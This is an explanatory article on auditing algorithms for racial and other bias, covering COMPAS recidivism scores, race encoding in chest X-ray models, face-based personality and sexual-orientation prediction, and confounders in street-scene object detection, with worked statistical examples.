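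They also found people with long criminal records who had the lowest possible violence score. One had 40 prior charges, including armed robbery. According to the guide, no other answers can offset such a record, so they suspect that someone entered the data wrongly or left something out. A secret formula makes such errors hard to challenge. One prisoner found a mistake on his form after he was denied parole, but could not show that it had changed his score.

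Finally, they added race to the models that predicted the part of the score age did not explain. The typical error fell by only 1.5% to 3%. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once one accounts for age and criminal history, and that ProPublica's mistake was to assume that the effect of age was linear.

ProPublica's published regression used three age bands instead of a straight line, so this criticism does not quite apply to it. But the bands have a similar weakness, because they treat a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old as the same age, although the reconstructed curve puts them about 0.7 points apart. If Black defendants in the middle band were younger than white ones, the race coefficient would include some of the effect of age.

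### Removing race from every input

To measure how much a model relies on race and its proxies together, Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, propose changing all the other inputs until they no longer reveal race, then running the same model on the changed data. The influence of race is the resulting loss of accuracy:

influence = accuracy on the original data − accuracy on the changed data.

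For a numerical input such as age, the auditor ranks people within each racial group, then replaces each person's value with the median of the groups' values at that rank. If the file contained only Black and white defendants, this would be the midpoint of two ages, so the median Black defendant, aged 27, and the median white defendant, aged 33, would both become 30. The groups then have the same distribution of ages, but the order within each group is unchanged, so the model can still use age to tell people apart. For an input with categories, such as type of charge, the auditor reassigns as few people as possible until each category is equally common in every group.

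To check the result, the auditor tries to predict race from the changed data. She calculates the error rate for each group and averages the rates, so guessing between two groups gives an error of one half. The changes have worked if no method does much better than guessing. But because the procedure changes one input at a time, combinations of inputs may still reveal race.

In a test on artificial data, three inputs carried identical information, but a decision tree used only the first. An older method assigned influence only to that input. The new method assigned nearly the same influence to all three, because removing the information in any one of them meant removing it from the others.

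Besides the artificial data, the 2016 study used census data on income, German credit records, chemistry experiments and records of 38,624 prisoners whom 15 states released in 1994. The researchers did not test COMPAS but trained their own models to predict which prisoners the police would arrest again within three years. Prior arrests, age at release and time served influenced the predictions most, and sex was among the least influential features.

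An expanded version, *Auditing black-box models for indirect influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2017), leaves out the prison data and adds an audit based on ProPublica's file. Since the researchers could not run COMPAS, they audited two standard classifiers that imitated it, a decision tree and a support vector machine. Both had race as an input and predicted whether a defendant's COMPAS score was low, medium or high with an accuracy of 0.63. Removing information about race lowered the accuracy by 0.24 for the decision tree but by only 0.06 for the support vector machine.

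They also derived 69 if-then rules that imitate the scores, 36 of which mentioned race. When they replaced these with versions that were almost as accurate but used as little racial information as possible, only 18 still mentioned race. They present this as a demonstration of the technique, not as a finding about how COMPAS works.

### Why the audits disagree

| | Race | Age | Criminal history |
|---|---|---|---|
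| ProPublica | Higher scores for Black defendants with the same recorded traits | The strongest predictor | Each prior offense raises the odds of a higher score by 31% |
| Tan and colleagues | Black defendants' scores are higher than outcomes warrant | Matches outcomes from 20 to 70, but too low at 18 and 19 | Matches outcomes |
| Rudin and colleagues | Weak dependence at most | Strong dependence, along a curve | Weak dependence |
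| Adler and colleagues, on imitations | Large influence in one, small in the other | Large influence | Large influence of juvenile charges |

The curve that Rudin and colleagues found is highest for the youngest defendants, while the imitation by Tan and colleagues gives them a low risk. These results could both be right, because the curve describes the lowest scores at each age and the imitation describes typical scores. If 18-year-olds tend to have few of the unrecorded problems that raise a score, their typical score could be low even though the formula penalizes youth. The imitation may also be wrong about this group, since only 3% of the people in the file were between 18 and 20.

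The audits measure different things about criminal history. Tan and colleagues compared the shape of two curves and found that the score rises with prior offenses much as reoffending does. Rudin and colleagues found that criminal history can explain little of the score after accounting for age. A score can rise steadily with prior offenses and still vary widely among people with the same number of them if it also depends on dozens of unrecorded answers.

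The results on race differ partly because the audits hold different things equal. ProPublica, like Rudin and colleagues, compares people of similar age and criminal history. Adler and colleagues count any information about race that those variables carry as part of race's influence, so they could find such an influence even in the rule that flags everyone aged 24 or younger.

The size of the prediction errors explains why ProPublica found a clear racial gap and Rudin and colleagues a weak dependence. In one of the models that Rudin and colleagues trained, adding race reduced the typical error from 0.520 to 0.506. If two groups of equal size differ by an average of *d*, knowing a person's group reduces the squared error by *d*²/4, so *d* is about 0.24 here. That is as much as the score changes over four years of age for someone under 33. A gap of this size hardly helps to predict one person's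 score, because the prediction can easily be off by half a point in either direction, but it can push noticeably more Black defendants over the line between low and medium risk.

The source of that gap is still unclear. For every imitation that used race, Rudin and colleagues found another that was almost as accurate without it. Adler and colleagues audited two equally accurate imitations that relied on race to very different degrees. If equivant published the formula, an auditor could see exactly how much weight it gives to age and prior arrests. The formula would have no entry for race, but the auditor would still have to decide whether a court may hold a defendant's job prospects or a parent's prison record against him.

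## Medical images: race that a model can detect and race that it uses

An auditor can delete race from a loan application, or change it and see whether the decision changes, but a chest X-ray has no entry for race. If a neural network can work out a patient's race from the image, its diagnoses might still depend on race. The auditor has to find out whether the network can detect race, and then whether its diagnoses depend on what it detects.

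### Race in X-rays

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, a task radiologists generally believe is almost impossible. The images included two large public collections of chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital and CheXpert from Stanford.

The study measures success by the *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which here is the probability that the network gives a higher "Black" score to a randomly chosen Black patient than to a randomly chosen patient of another race. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect network scores 1. The chest X-ray networks scored 0.94 to 0.99 on new patients from the collection they were trained on, and 0.96 to 0.98 on other collections. Networks for other types of image scored 0.92 on neck images,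 0.91 on hand images and 0.81 on mammograms.

Gichoya and colleagues then looked for an ordinary explanation by testing how well they could predict race from recorded facts about the patients, without the images.

| Information available | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.94 to 0.99 |
| Body-mass index | at most 0.55 |
| Diagnoses | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and build together | 0.64 to 0.65 |
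| Mammogram | 0.81 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |

The AUC was still 0.94 among patients whose X-rays showed no disease. It hardly fell when the researchers clipped the brightest parts of the image to hide differences in bone density. In most cases, networks could detect race almost as well from one ninth of the image as from the whole. They also did well on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

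A network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases scored only 0.75, which fits less well with the other checks. Balancing the data may have left fewer images to learn from, or disease may explain more than those checks suggest. A list of diagnoses can record heart failure, but an X-ray also shows how large the heart is. Poor predictions from the list therefore do not prove that the network does not use disease, and Gichoya and colleagues accept that a combination of such features could be partly responsible.

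The way hospitals take the images could also contribute to race detection. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites earlier work that found patient position to be a major factor. Much simpler data can also reveal race. In *Bias in vital signs*, a model distinguished Black patients from white patients using measurements such as pulse and blood pressure, with an AUC of 0.74, or 0.78 when the researchers matched patients exactly on age.

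### The same question in heart ultrasound

Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, got a very different result with ultrasound videos of the heart. They trained a network on 99,909 patients at Stanford and tested it at Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles. There, the network predicted sex with an AUC of 0.85, but its AUC for race was only 0.71 for Black patients, 0.66 for Asian patients and 0.63 for white patients.

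A model given only the Cedars-Sinai patients' illnesses could separate white patients from the rest with an AUC of 0.62. Chronic kidney disease, for example, appeared in 41% of the records for Black patients and 25% of those for white patients. Many such illnesses change how the heart looks, so a network could predict race moderately well just by detecting them.

To test the effect of a confounder, Duffy and colleagues varied the mix of patients in the training data and kept everything else, including the number of patients, the same. In one version, half of the white patients and half of the others were men. In another, 80% of the white patients were men and 80% of the others were women. In the most extreme version, all the white patients were men and all the others were women, so a network that recognized sex could also tell white patients from the others. They did the same with age, dividing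 patients at 65.

The AUC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85 depending on the mix, and the highest values were about the same as the network's AUC for age or sex. When the researchers instead varied the racial mix and had the network predict age or sex, the AUC stayed between 0.80 and 0.84, so race barely helped with those tasks.

Sex can be a strong confounder only if the shares of men differ greatly between the racial groups. A network that perfectly recognized sex but nothing else would have an AUC for race of 0.5 plus half the difference between those shares. If one group were 80% men and the other 20%, the AUC would be 0.8. In the Cedars-Sinai data, 58.5% of white patients and 54.1% of Black patients were men, which gives only 0.52. Sex alone therefore cannot explain even the modest results for ultrasound. Duffy and colleagues expect that many features contribute, including signs of illness.

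The experiment shows that a confounder can make a model appear to detect race, but it doesn't show that this happened with X-rays. In the ultrasound study, recorded illnesses predicted race about as well as the videos did. In the X-ray study, the recorded traits combined reached only 0.65, while the images reached more than 0.95, so a confounder that explained the result would have to be something missing from the records. Duffy and colleagues decline to extend their findings to other kinds of image.

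*Non-Causal Inference*, a blog post from the ultrasound group, goes further and argues that an AUC of 0.99 is impossible without shortcuts because people report their race inconsistently. Inconsistent labels do limit the AUC. If 5% of the patients in each of two equal groups had ticked the other box at random, a network that recognized race perfectly would score only 0.95. But a network that uses a shortcut has the same limit, unless the shortcut follows the recorded label more closely than race does. The post reports no test on X-rays, and the labels in a few American hospitals may be more consistent than it assumes.

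An auditor doesn't need to settle that dispute, because a diagnosis could depend on race no matter which signs reveal it. Gichoya and colleagues wrote that AI models that can detect race "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different health outcomes for different racial groups. They based this claim on earlier reports of unequal accuracy and did not test it.

### What a probe can show

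In a network that detects disease, the final layer weighs the activations it receives from earlier layers to produce a diagnosis. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a *probe*, on the same activations to predict something else, such as race. If the probe can predict race, the activations contain information about race.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, explain why this does not show that the diagnosis depends on race. Suppose that *D* is 1 for an ill patient and −1 for a healthy one, that *R* is 1 for a Black patient and −1 for a white one, and that the network has just two activations:

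*a* = *D* + *R* and *b* = *D* − *R*.

The final layer adds the two activations, *D* + *R* and *D* − *R*, and gets 2*D*, a perfect diagnosis in which race cancels out. A probe subtracts the second from the first and gets 2*R*, so it identifies race perfectly. The final layer and the probe use the same activations with different weights. An auditor would learn more from a failed probe, because a final layer of the same form could not extract race from those activations either.

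Glocker and colleagues showed the problem by training the same kind of probe on four networks and testing each one on CheXpert images. The table gives the range of AUCs across white, Asian and Black patients.

| What the network had learned before the probe | AUC of the probe for race |
|---|---|
| To detect disease, from all patients | 0.78 to 0.80 |
| To detect disease, from white patients only | 0.77 to 0.79 |
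| To classify everyday photographs | 0.77 to 0.79 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.67 to 0.75 |

The network trained on photographs had not been trained on any X-rays, so it can't have learned to detect race in them. Its activations kept enough information from the image for the probe to detect race. An auditor who tested only the disease network and found 0.78 might have concluded that it had learned to recognize race. This method of freezing a network and training a new final layer for another task is a form of *transfer learning*. Gichoya and colleagues had used it for the same purpose.

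### Resampling the test set

Auditors can also start from the errors a network makes. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari et al., 2021) drew attention to underdiagnosis, which means wrongly declaring a patient healthy. Later studies cite its finding that Black, female and younger patients were underdiagnosed more often.

Glocker and colleagues asked whether such gaps came from the network or from the mix of patients in the test set. Black patients in CheXpert were five to eight years younger on average than the other patients, and in MIMIC-CXR 38% of Black patients' scans were free of disease, compared with 29% of white patients' scans. A difference in age alone can create a gap. Suppose a network misses disease in 30% of young patients who are ill and 15% of older ones. If 60% of the ill Black patients are young, but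 only 30% of the ill white patients are, the network will miss disease in 24% of the ill Black patients and 19.5% of the ill white patients, even though it treats people of the same age alike.

To remove such differences, the researchers drew new test sets from the old ones, picking some scans several times and others not at all, so that the racial groups matched in size, age and rates of disease. This is statistical control through the choice of test cases instead of a regression or a conditional test. They did not retrain the network, and they kept a single threshold for everyone, which they had set so that 20% of all scans without the condition would give a false positive.

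| Error | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease present but scan called clear, CheXpert | 20% → 20% | 20% → 20% | 23% → 20% |
| Disease present but scan called clear, MIMIC-CXR | 19% → 20% | 17% → 19% | 25% → 21% |
| Fluid around the lungs missed, CheXpert | 23% → 22% | 22% → 20% | 29% → 28% |
| Fluid around the lungs missed, MIMIC-CXR | 16% → 15% | 16% → 18% | 21% → 20% |

The arrows run from the original test set to the resampled one. After resampling, the underdiagnosis gap between Black and white patients disappeared in CheXpert and fell from 6 points to 1 in MIMIC-CXR. The gap in missed pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) stayed at 6 and 5 points, respectively. When the researchers tested each network on the other hospital's patients, the gaps were similar to those of the network trained at that hospital, which also suggests that the mix of patients caused the underdiagnosis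 gap.

Resampling has the same weakness as other controls because it relies on recorded diagnoses to balance disease rates. If doctors had systematically missed illness in one group, the balanced test set would contain the same errors. The resampled test set also differs from the hospital's actual patient population. In that population, the network was still more likely to classify a scan as clear when the patient was Black and had a disease. These errors can harm patients even though a difference in age explains the disparity.

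### Looking for race in the activations

To find out whether the remaining gap came from the use of race, Glocker and colleagues trained a network to predict disease, sex and race at the same time, which is called *multitask learning*. They reasoned that if race helped to detect disease, giving the network racial labels during training should change how well it diagnosed. The AUC for disease stayed within about 0.01 of the original. A network that had already learned to detect race might not benefit from the labels, but the probe results are evidence against this explanation. The probe on the disease network predicted race with an AUC about 0.17 lower than the network trained on the labels.

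The researchers also inspected the activations with *principal component analysis*, which finds the directions in which data vary most. In the multitask network, the first direction mainly separated patients by sex and the second by disease, while race appeared mainly in the third and fourth. Since these directions are at right angles, the network seemed to store race and disease separately. The ordinary disease network showed no clear pattern by race. The final scores for fluid around the lungs were still distributed differently for Black patients. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the network used race, but warned that plots like these can miss weak links.

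Later that year, the same group reported a more worrying result in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023). They studied a *foundation model*, a network trained on a very large collection of images so that others can build their own classifiers on its activations. They compared groups along the three main directions that separated ill patients from healthy ones. Ten of 12 comparisons by sex and race showed significant differences in the foundation model, compared with four of 12 in the ordinary disease network.

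Classifiers built on the foundation model also did worse for some groups, even on resampled test sets. The researchers scored each classifier by taking the share of ill patients it caught and subtracting the share of healthy patients it wrongly flagged. For fluid around the lungs, this score was about 11% lower for Black patients than the average across groups. The differences in accuracy occurred alongside the differences in the activations, but the study did not test whether removing the differences in the activations would make the differences in accuracy disappear.

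### A model and three radiologists

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, compared radiologists with CheXzero, a model trained on X-rays paired with radiologists' written reports, without separate labels for disease. On 666 CheXpert images, the model detected three conditions about as well as three radiologists or better, with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.94. But the gaps between groups in missed diagnoses were larger for the model than for the radiologists.

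The researchers then chose 480 X-rays, balanced by patients' age, sex and race, and asked three other radiologists to guess these traits. The radiologists did fairly well on sex, worse on age, and barely better than chance on race. A probe on CheXzero's activations identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78 and women with an AUC of 0.92. This comparison favors the model, because the researchers trained the probe for the task and gave the radiologists no practice.

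Yang and colleagues suggest that the encoded information might cause the underdiagnosis, but a probe can't establish that. They also tried mentioning a patient's sex, age or race in the text prompt, which narrowed the gaps for some conditions but not for others. This shows that the written information can affect the output, but it doesn't show whether the model was using the traits it could detect in the image.

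### Taking race out of the activations

In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use the patient traits they encode. Using 230,697 images of 60,518 patients from MIMIC-CXR, they separately measured how well a probe could detect a trait, how much diagnosis worsened when they removed the trait, and how accuracy differed between groups. They examined 24 traits, including race, sex, age and 20 illnesses, along with ten findings that a radiologist might report. The main tests used six models trained without MIMIC-CXR.

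Their method of removal is called *residualization*. For each activation, a linear regression predicts its value from the trait, and the researchers subtract the prediction. Suppose an activation averages 3 for Black patients and 1 for white patients. Subtracting 3 from the first group's values and 1 from the second's leaves both with an average of 0, while the differences within each group remain. The researchers then train a new classifier on what is left and calculate

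dependence = AUC with the original activations − AUC with the residualized ones.

They also calculated the odds ratio between each trait and each finding, for example between heart failure and an enlarged heart. They averaged the absolute values of the ratios' logarithms so that ratios above and below 1 would not cancel out. The table converts these averages back into ratios.

| Trait | AUC of the probe | Average absolute log odds ratio | Equivalent odds ratio | Fall in AUC after removal |
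|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.383 | 1.47 | 0.018 |
| Atrial fibrillation (irregular heartbeat) | 0.775 | 0.347 | 1.41 | 0.015 |
| Age | not comparable | 0.226 | 1.25 | 0.012 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.830 | 0.237 | 1.27 | 0.0015 |
| Sex | 0.942 | 0.091 | 1.10 | less than 0.001 |

Sex was the easiest trait to detect, but removing it made almost no difference. Heart failure was harder to detect, but removing it made the most difference, which makes medical sense because heart failure enlarges the heart and causes fluid to collect. Across all combinations of trait, finding and model, the odds ratio accounted for about half of the variation in dependence. The order of the traits was nearly the same in all six models, despite large differences in their design and training.

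Race is an exception to the pattern. Its average odds ratio is slightly higher than age's, yet removing race reduced accuracy only an eighth as much as removing age did. Kim and colleagues explain that race was related to only a few findings, mostly through illnesses that are more common in one group. Race adds little once those illnesses are visible in the image.

Removing race barely narrowed the gap in accuracy either. With four racial groups, the AUC was on average 0.071 higher for the best-served group than for the worst-served. This gap was 0.070 after removing race, 0.079 after removing heart failure and atrial fibrillation, and 0.079 after removing all three. CheXzero, the model in the comparison with radiologists, had a gap of 0.059, and removing race lowered its overall AUC by only 0.0013.

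These results count against the simple explanation that a model detects race, uses it to diagnose, and therefore performs worse for some groups. But Kim and colleagues name several limits. Residualization removes only information that a linear model can recover, and a more flexible probe could still identify race from the treated activations with an AUC of 0.91. A stronger, nonlinear removal method gave the same ranking of five main traits, though it also left some information behind. The models were also frozen, while hospitals often use models trained further for a particular task. The patients came from one hospital, many of them from intensive care, and no other public collection of chest X-rays has the linked medical records needed to repeat the full analysis.

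Another limit is that the researchers train a new classifier after each removal, so a small fall in AUC shows that a classifier can do without race, not that the original one did. A classifier could also use race without changing the AUC within each group. If it added the same amount to every Black patient's score, the order of patients within each group would stay the same, and so would each group's AUC, but more Black patients would cross the threshold for a positive diagnosis.

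### Gaps at the threshold

The gaps between racial groups in chest X-ray models appear mostly when a threshold is applied to the models' scores. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 such classifiers, built on nine public models. No classifier showed a statistically significant racial gap in AUC at either of the two hospitals with data on race, but 107 showed significant gaps in false positives at the Boston hospital and 54 did at Stanford. In Boston, the typical classifier gave 12 more false positives per 100 healthy scans in the racial group with the highest rate than in the group with the lowest, compared with a difference of about 4 expected by chance.

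Small samples vary, so the measured gap between the best and worst of several groups is above zero even if the model serves all of them equally well. For the Boston classifiers, Lotfinia and colleagues found a typical AUC gap of 0.060 and calculated that chance would produce 0.046. Much of the 0.071 gap that Kim and colleagues measured in the same hospital's data may therefore be noise, which would help to explain why removing race did not change it.

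The hospital can be a confounder too. When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled patients from both hospitals, the typical gap in false positives was 21 per 100, much larger than in either hospital alone. All the Hispanic patients and most of the Black patients came from Boston, while most of the Asian patients came from Stanford. Comparing only patients from the same hospital, with the same type of X-ray and in the same age band, still left significant gaps in 88 of the 117 classifiers. Glocker and colleagues had removed most of the underdiagnosis gap by resampling, but they looked at a different error and also balanced rates of disease. Similar gaps appeared in classifiers built on a network with random weights, so they can arise even when a model has learned nothing about race.

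In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) removed information about age, sex and race together and then measured errors at the threshold. In one model, patients under 40 were wrongly declared healthy 16.7 percentage points more often than the largest age group before the removal, and 5.4 points more often after it. In another model, the gap fell from 13.6 to 10.1 points. Removing information that a linear model can detect can therefore change who gets a wrong diagnosis, even though Kim and colleagues saw no change in the AUC gaps by age after removing information about age and two heart conditions.

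The results for race were inconclusive. On the first model, the gap between Black and white patients fell from 9.5 points to 4.4, but the confidence interval for that change included zero. On the second model, the gap fell only from 10.6 points to 9.6. Both estimates come from just three training runs.

Even the clearer result for age doesn't show that the original model was flawed. Older people are ill more often, so a doctor would also take age into account. But a model that uses age will tend to miss disease in the young, and an auditor has to decide whether the gain in overall accuracy justifies those errors.

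Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that hospitals examine the threshold for each group before retraining a model. Separate thresholds could equalize the false positives without changing the model. The hospital would then use each patient's recorded race to decide which scans to flag, and it would have to justify doing so.

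## Photographs of people: traits, errors and what lies behind them

As with X-rays, a network may predict something about a person from a photograph without anyone knowing which part of the image it used. This matters in hiring, where some firms already use AI to assess applicants' personalities and keep their algorithms secret. A score based on a face might reflect a trait relevant to the job, or race, wealth or the quality of the photograph.

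### Personality scores for 96,000 graduates

Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, scored the LinkedIn photographs of 96,000 MBA graduates on the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They report that the scores predict pay and career moves, and that people earn more in occupations that suit their traits. A 2025 draft by Guenzel and colleagues gives detailed figures.

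Kachur and colleagues developed the software by collecting photographs and personality questionnaire answers from volunteers, then training neural networks to predict the answers from the faces. The predictions correlated with the answers at 0.14 to 0.36, depending on the trait. At a correlation of 0.25, the photo score and the questionnaire share only about 6% of their variation. The MBA graduates took no personality test, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where two of the researchers work, so we don't know how well the photo scores would match these graduates' own answers.

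LinkedIn does not show pay either. A data company, Revelio Labs, estimated it from each person's job title, employer, location, experience and seniority. Two people with the same job and experience at the same firm would get roughly the same estimate whatever they earned, so the study mostly measures which jobs people get.

The researchers regressed first salary after the MBA on the five scores, separately for men and women. They then ranked people by the salary their photo scores predicted and compared the top fifth with the bottom fifth.

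| Controls, added one after another | Pay gap, men | Pay gap, women |
|---|---|---|
| Graduation year | 8.4% | 11.8% |
| Race | 10.9% | 11.5% |
| Attractiveness and features of the photo | 4.6% | 8.6% |
| Age at graduation | 4.8% | 6.2% |
| Business school | 4.3% | 4.7% |

The photo features include blurriness, glasses, facial expression, apparent age and signs of retouching. For men, the remaining gap is about $6,700 a year at the average salary. Comparing only people in the same occupation reduces the gap to 2.8% for men and 4.2% for women. Controlling for grades and test scores, which the researchers had for some graduates of top schools, hardly changed the gap.

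The gap between the top and bottom fifths can't be negative, because the regression itself determines which traits count as desirable. Replacing the traits with five random numbers per person would still produce some gap. Judging from the published standard errors, that gap would be about 1% for men's first salaries and 2% for women's, so the study's gaps of 4.3% and 4.7% are probably real. But the regression with test scores included only 217 women, and random numbers would give that group a gap of about 15%, nearly as large as the 16% in the study. According to an article from McGill University, a similar problem arises when a network is tested for 18 traits on small sets of photographs, because it will appear to succeed on a couple of them by luck.

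Guenzel and colleagues also report that the photo personality scores predict pay more strongly than attractiveness does, but they compare the top and bottom fifths of the personality scores with a difference of only one standard deviation in attractiveness. If attractiveness follows a bell curve, the averages of its top and bottom fifths are 2.8 standard deviations apart. Each standard deviation goes with 1.4% higher pay for men, so the equivalent gap is 3.9%, almost as large as the 4.3% for personality.

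### What the scores may be picking up

Among men, adding attractiveness and features of the photo to the controls cuts the gap by more than half, so much of the original relationship came from these confounders or from something related to them. The controls can even reverse the apparent effect of a trait on earnings. Women who score one standard deviation higher on extraversion earn 1.0% less when the researchers control only for graduation year, but 1.4% more with all the controls.

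The remaining gap could reflect things the study does not measure, such as grooming, hairstyle, family wealth or whether the person paid a professional photographer. Race may also remain a factor, because the researchers used software to guess it from names and photographs, and controlling for an inaccurate measure of race removes only part of its influence. In a smaller sample, these guesses correlated at 0.77 with graduates' own reports of being Black and at 0.51 with reports of being Hispanic.

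To check whether the scores depend on the particular photograph, the researchers compared two pictures of each of 273 people, taken about eight years apart on average. People who scored higher in one picture tended to score higher in the other, and smiling affected the scores less than who was in the picture. These checks make it less likely that the lighting on one day explains the results, but they don't rule out wealth or grooming, which can also stay much the same for eight years.

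Another possibility is that employers respond to faces. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* describes how people quickly judge trustworthiness and competence from facial features. These judgments affect votes, criminal sentences and careers, although researchers widely consider them errors. If employers prefer faces that look conscientious, a network that recognizes such faces will predict pay even if the people who have them are no more conscientious than anyone else.

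Controlling for more variables would not solve this problem, because the employers would react to the same features as the network. The researchers would need to measure how well people work without relying on the opinion of anyone who has seen them. Asking a language model to judge the faces would not help either. Dolan (2026) reports in *Popular AI models use arbitrary facial features to predict criminality* that these models also use facial features to judge people's competence, and even how likely they are to commit crimes.

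### The dispute over dating photographs

An earlier dispute shows how hard it is to find out which cues a network uses. In 2017 Wang and Kosinski trained a network on photographs of white Americans, mostly from dating sites, to predict whether they were gay or straight. Leuner (2018), in *A Replication Study*, recounts that the network's AUC from a single photograph was 0.81 for men and 0.71 for women. Human judges scored 0.61 and 0.54, and guessing would score 0.5.

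Wang and Kosinski also trained a model on only the positions and outlines of facial features. With five photographs per person, it scored 0.85 for men and 0.70 for women. They argued that people can't easily change the outline of their face, and that the result supported a theory that prenatal hormones influence both sexual orientation and facial shape.

Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell replied that the models could be using differences in how people present themselves. In the average faces that Wang and Kosinski published, the straight woman wore eye shadow and the lesbian did not. Both gay faces showed traces of glasses, and the straight man had more facial hair. In a survey of 8,000 Americans, people's descriptions of themselves showed similar differences. Answers to eight yes-or-no questions predicted women's orientation with an AUC of 0.70, about as well as the network did from a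 photograph.

They also offered camera angle as an explanation for the facial-shape model's results. A photograph taken from below makes the chin look larger and the nose shorter, so a habit of holding the camera at a certain height can look like a difference in anatomy. The nostrils were more visible in the average faces of straight men and lesbians, which suggested that these groups more often took pictures from below.

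### What blurring can show

Leuner repeated the experiment with 20,910 photographs from dating sites in many countries and added a new test. He shrank each face to a grid of 25 colored squares, which removed the shapes of the eyes, nose and jaw, and trained a model on these squares alone.

| What the model received, from one photograph | AUC, men | AUC, women |
|---|---|---|
| The face | 0.68 | 0.77 |
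| Positions of facial features | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 25 colored squares | 0.63 | 0.72 |

The colored squares predicted orientation as well as the facial shapes did. A network can therefore predict orientation better than chance without using anatomy, so its success alone is not evidence for the hormone theory. But the test doesn't show that the network trained on full photographs used color, because a separate model was trained on the blurred images. It also doesn't show where the differences in color came from, though Leuner suggests makeup, skin brightness, lighting, different phones, or the way each website processed its images.

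The websites are a serious confounder in this study. All the straight people's photographs came from one site, while about 90% of the gay men's and 93% of the lesbians' came from two others, judging by the download counts. A model could do well just by recognizing how each site adjusts brightness or compresses images. Using only photographs from the first site, which had both gay and straight users, would remove this confounder.

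Leuner also tested some of the cues that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had proposed. When he balanced the data so that half of the gay men and half of the straight men had facial hair, the AUC fell only from 0.68 to 0.67, so facial hair alone cannot explain the result. Balancing for glasses also gave 0.67, but that test was not very informative because gay and straight men already wore glasses equally often. Among women, 20% of lesbians and 4% of straight women wore glasses, but he had too few photographs to test the effect of this difference.

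He found no strong correlations between head angle and sexual orientation. The largest, 0.16, was for men tilting their heads to the side. If the angles follow a bell curve, tilt alone would give an AUC of about 0.59, better than the 0.5 expected by chance. He had also left out photographs taken from steep angles, which made it harder to detect an effect of camera height.

Leuner tested the models on three people who had each posed twice, changing their glasses, facial hair or makeup, and the camera angle. The predictions stayed the same for all three. With so few subjects and similar lighting in each pair, this is weak evidence that presentation doesn't affect the predictions.

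*Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs*, a study of 3,233 Danish political candidates, argues that once a classifier works, researchers should find out what in a face reveals the information. Many try to do this with *saliency maps*, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a network's output. But a highlighted jaw could mean that the network uses bone structure, a beard or the camera angle. No attribution method did well on images in the tests by Bilodeau and colleagues.

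### Should employers use such scores?

Guenzel and colleagues do not advocate using photo scores to screen job applicants. They call the practice "statistical discrimination in its most fundamental form," because it judges people by features they can hardly change. They consider racial and gender gaps the easier problem, since a firm could program its software to give equal results for each group. They find it harder to say whether a firm may reject one white man rather than another because of his face. Someone who had worked to become more conscientious might get no credit if the change didn't show in a photograph.

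The Marginal Revolution blog post *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (2025) called the MBA study impressive, while Gizmodo wrote that critics had already debunked attempts to read personality from faces. The most detailed criticism predates the study and concerns the software behind it. In *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* (2024), Andrews, Smart and Birhane compare the work of Kachur and colleagues, and of Wang and Kosinski, to physiognomy, the old practice of judging character from the face. They object that both teams treated accurate predictions as evidence that faces and inner traits share a biological cause. A correlation can't establish that, and Andrews and colleagues expect tools built on a wrong theory to harm people.

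The objection applies less directly to the MBA study, which leaves the mechanism to other researchers, but it still affects what an employer could claim. The study is good evidence that something in the photographs is related to the jobs people get. To justify using the score as a predictor, an employer would have to show that it predicts good work, and the study doesn't measure job performance.

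### Why a detector makes more mistakes for one group

Vision models can also treat groups differently by making more mistakes for one of them. As with the chest X-rays, the cause may be that one group's images are harder. In *ICON²*, Sudhakar, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) offer a way to look for such confounders without retraining the model. They tested software that finds cars, pedestrians and other objects in street scenes from New York City. They used each image's location to look up the neighborhood's median income, so their groups are places rather than people.

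*Average precision* is a score from 0 to 100 that rises when a detector finds more objects and falls when it raises more false alarms. For all objects together, the software scored 38.4 in low-income neighborhoods and 35.4 in high-income ones. However, it detected cars better in high-income neighborhoods.

ICON² first ranks the possible explanations: the size of the object, whether something partly hides it, the time of day, the weather and the type of scene. For each one, it calculates the score we would expect in neighborhood group *a* if only that factor mattered:

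expected score for *a* = Σ<sub>*e*</sub> P(*e* | *a*) × AP<sub>*e*</sub>.

Here *e* is a value of the factor, such as "small," P(*e* | *a*) is how common that value is in the group, and AP<sub>*e*</sub> is the detector's average precision for objects with that value across all groups. Suppose the average precision is 20 for small cars and 70 for large ones. If 60% of the cars in images from poor areas look small, and 50% of those from rich areas do, the expected scores are 40 and 45. A factor ranks high only if it affects detection and differs between the groups.

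The second step is to compare neighborhoods separately for each value of the factor, for example small cars with small cars, and average the remaining differences. The table shows the highest-ranked factor for each object. The spread is the standard deviation of the three income groups' scores.

| Object | Score by income: low, middle, high | Factor | Spread before control | Spread after control |
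|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 48.7, 49.6, 53.2 | Size | 2.38 | 1.20 |
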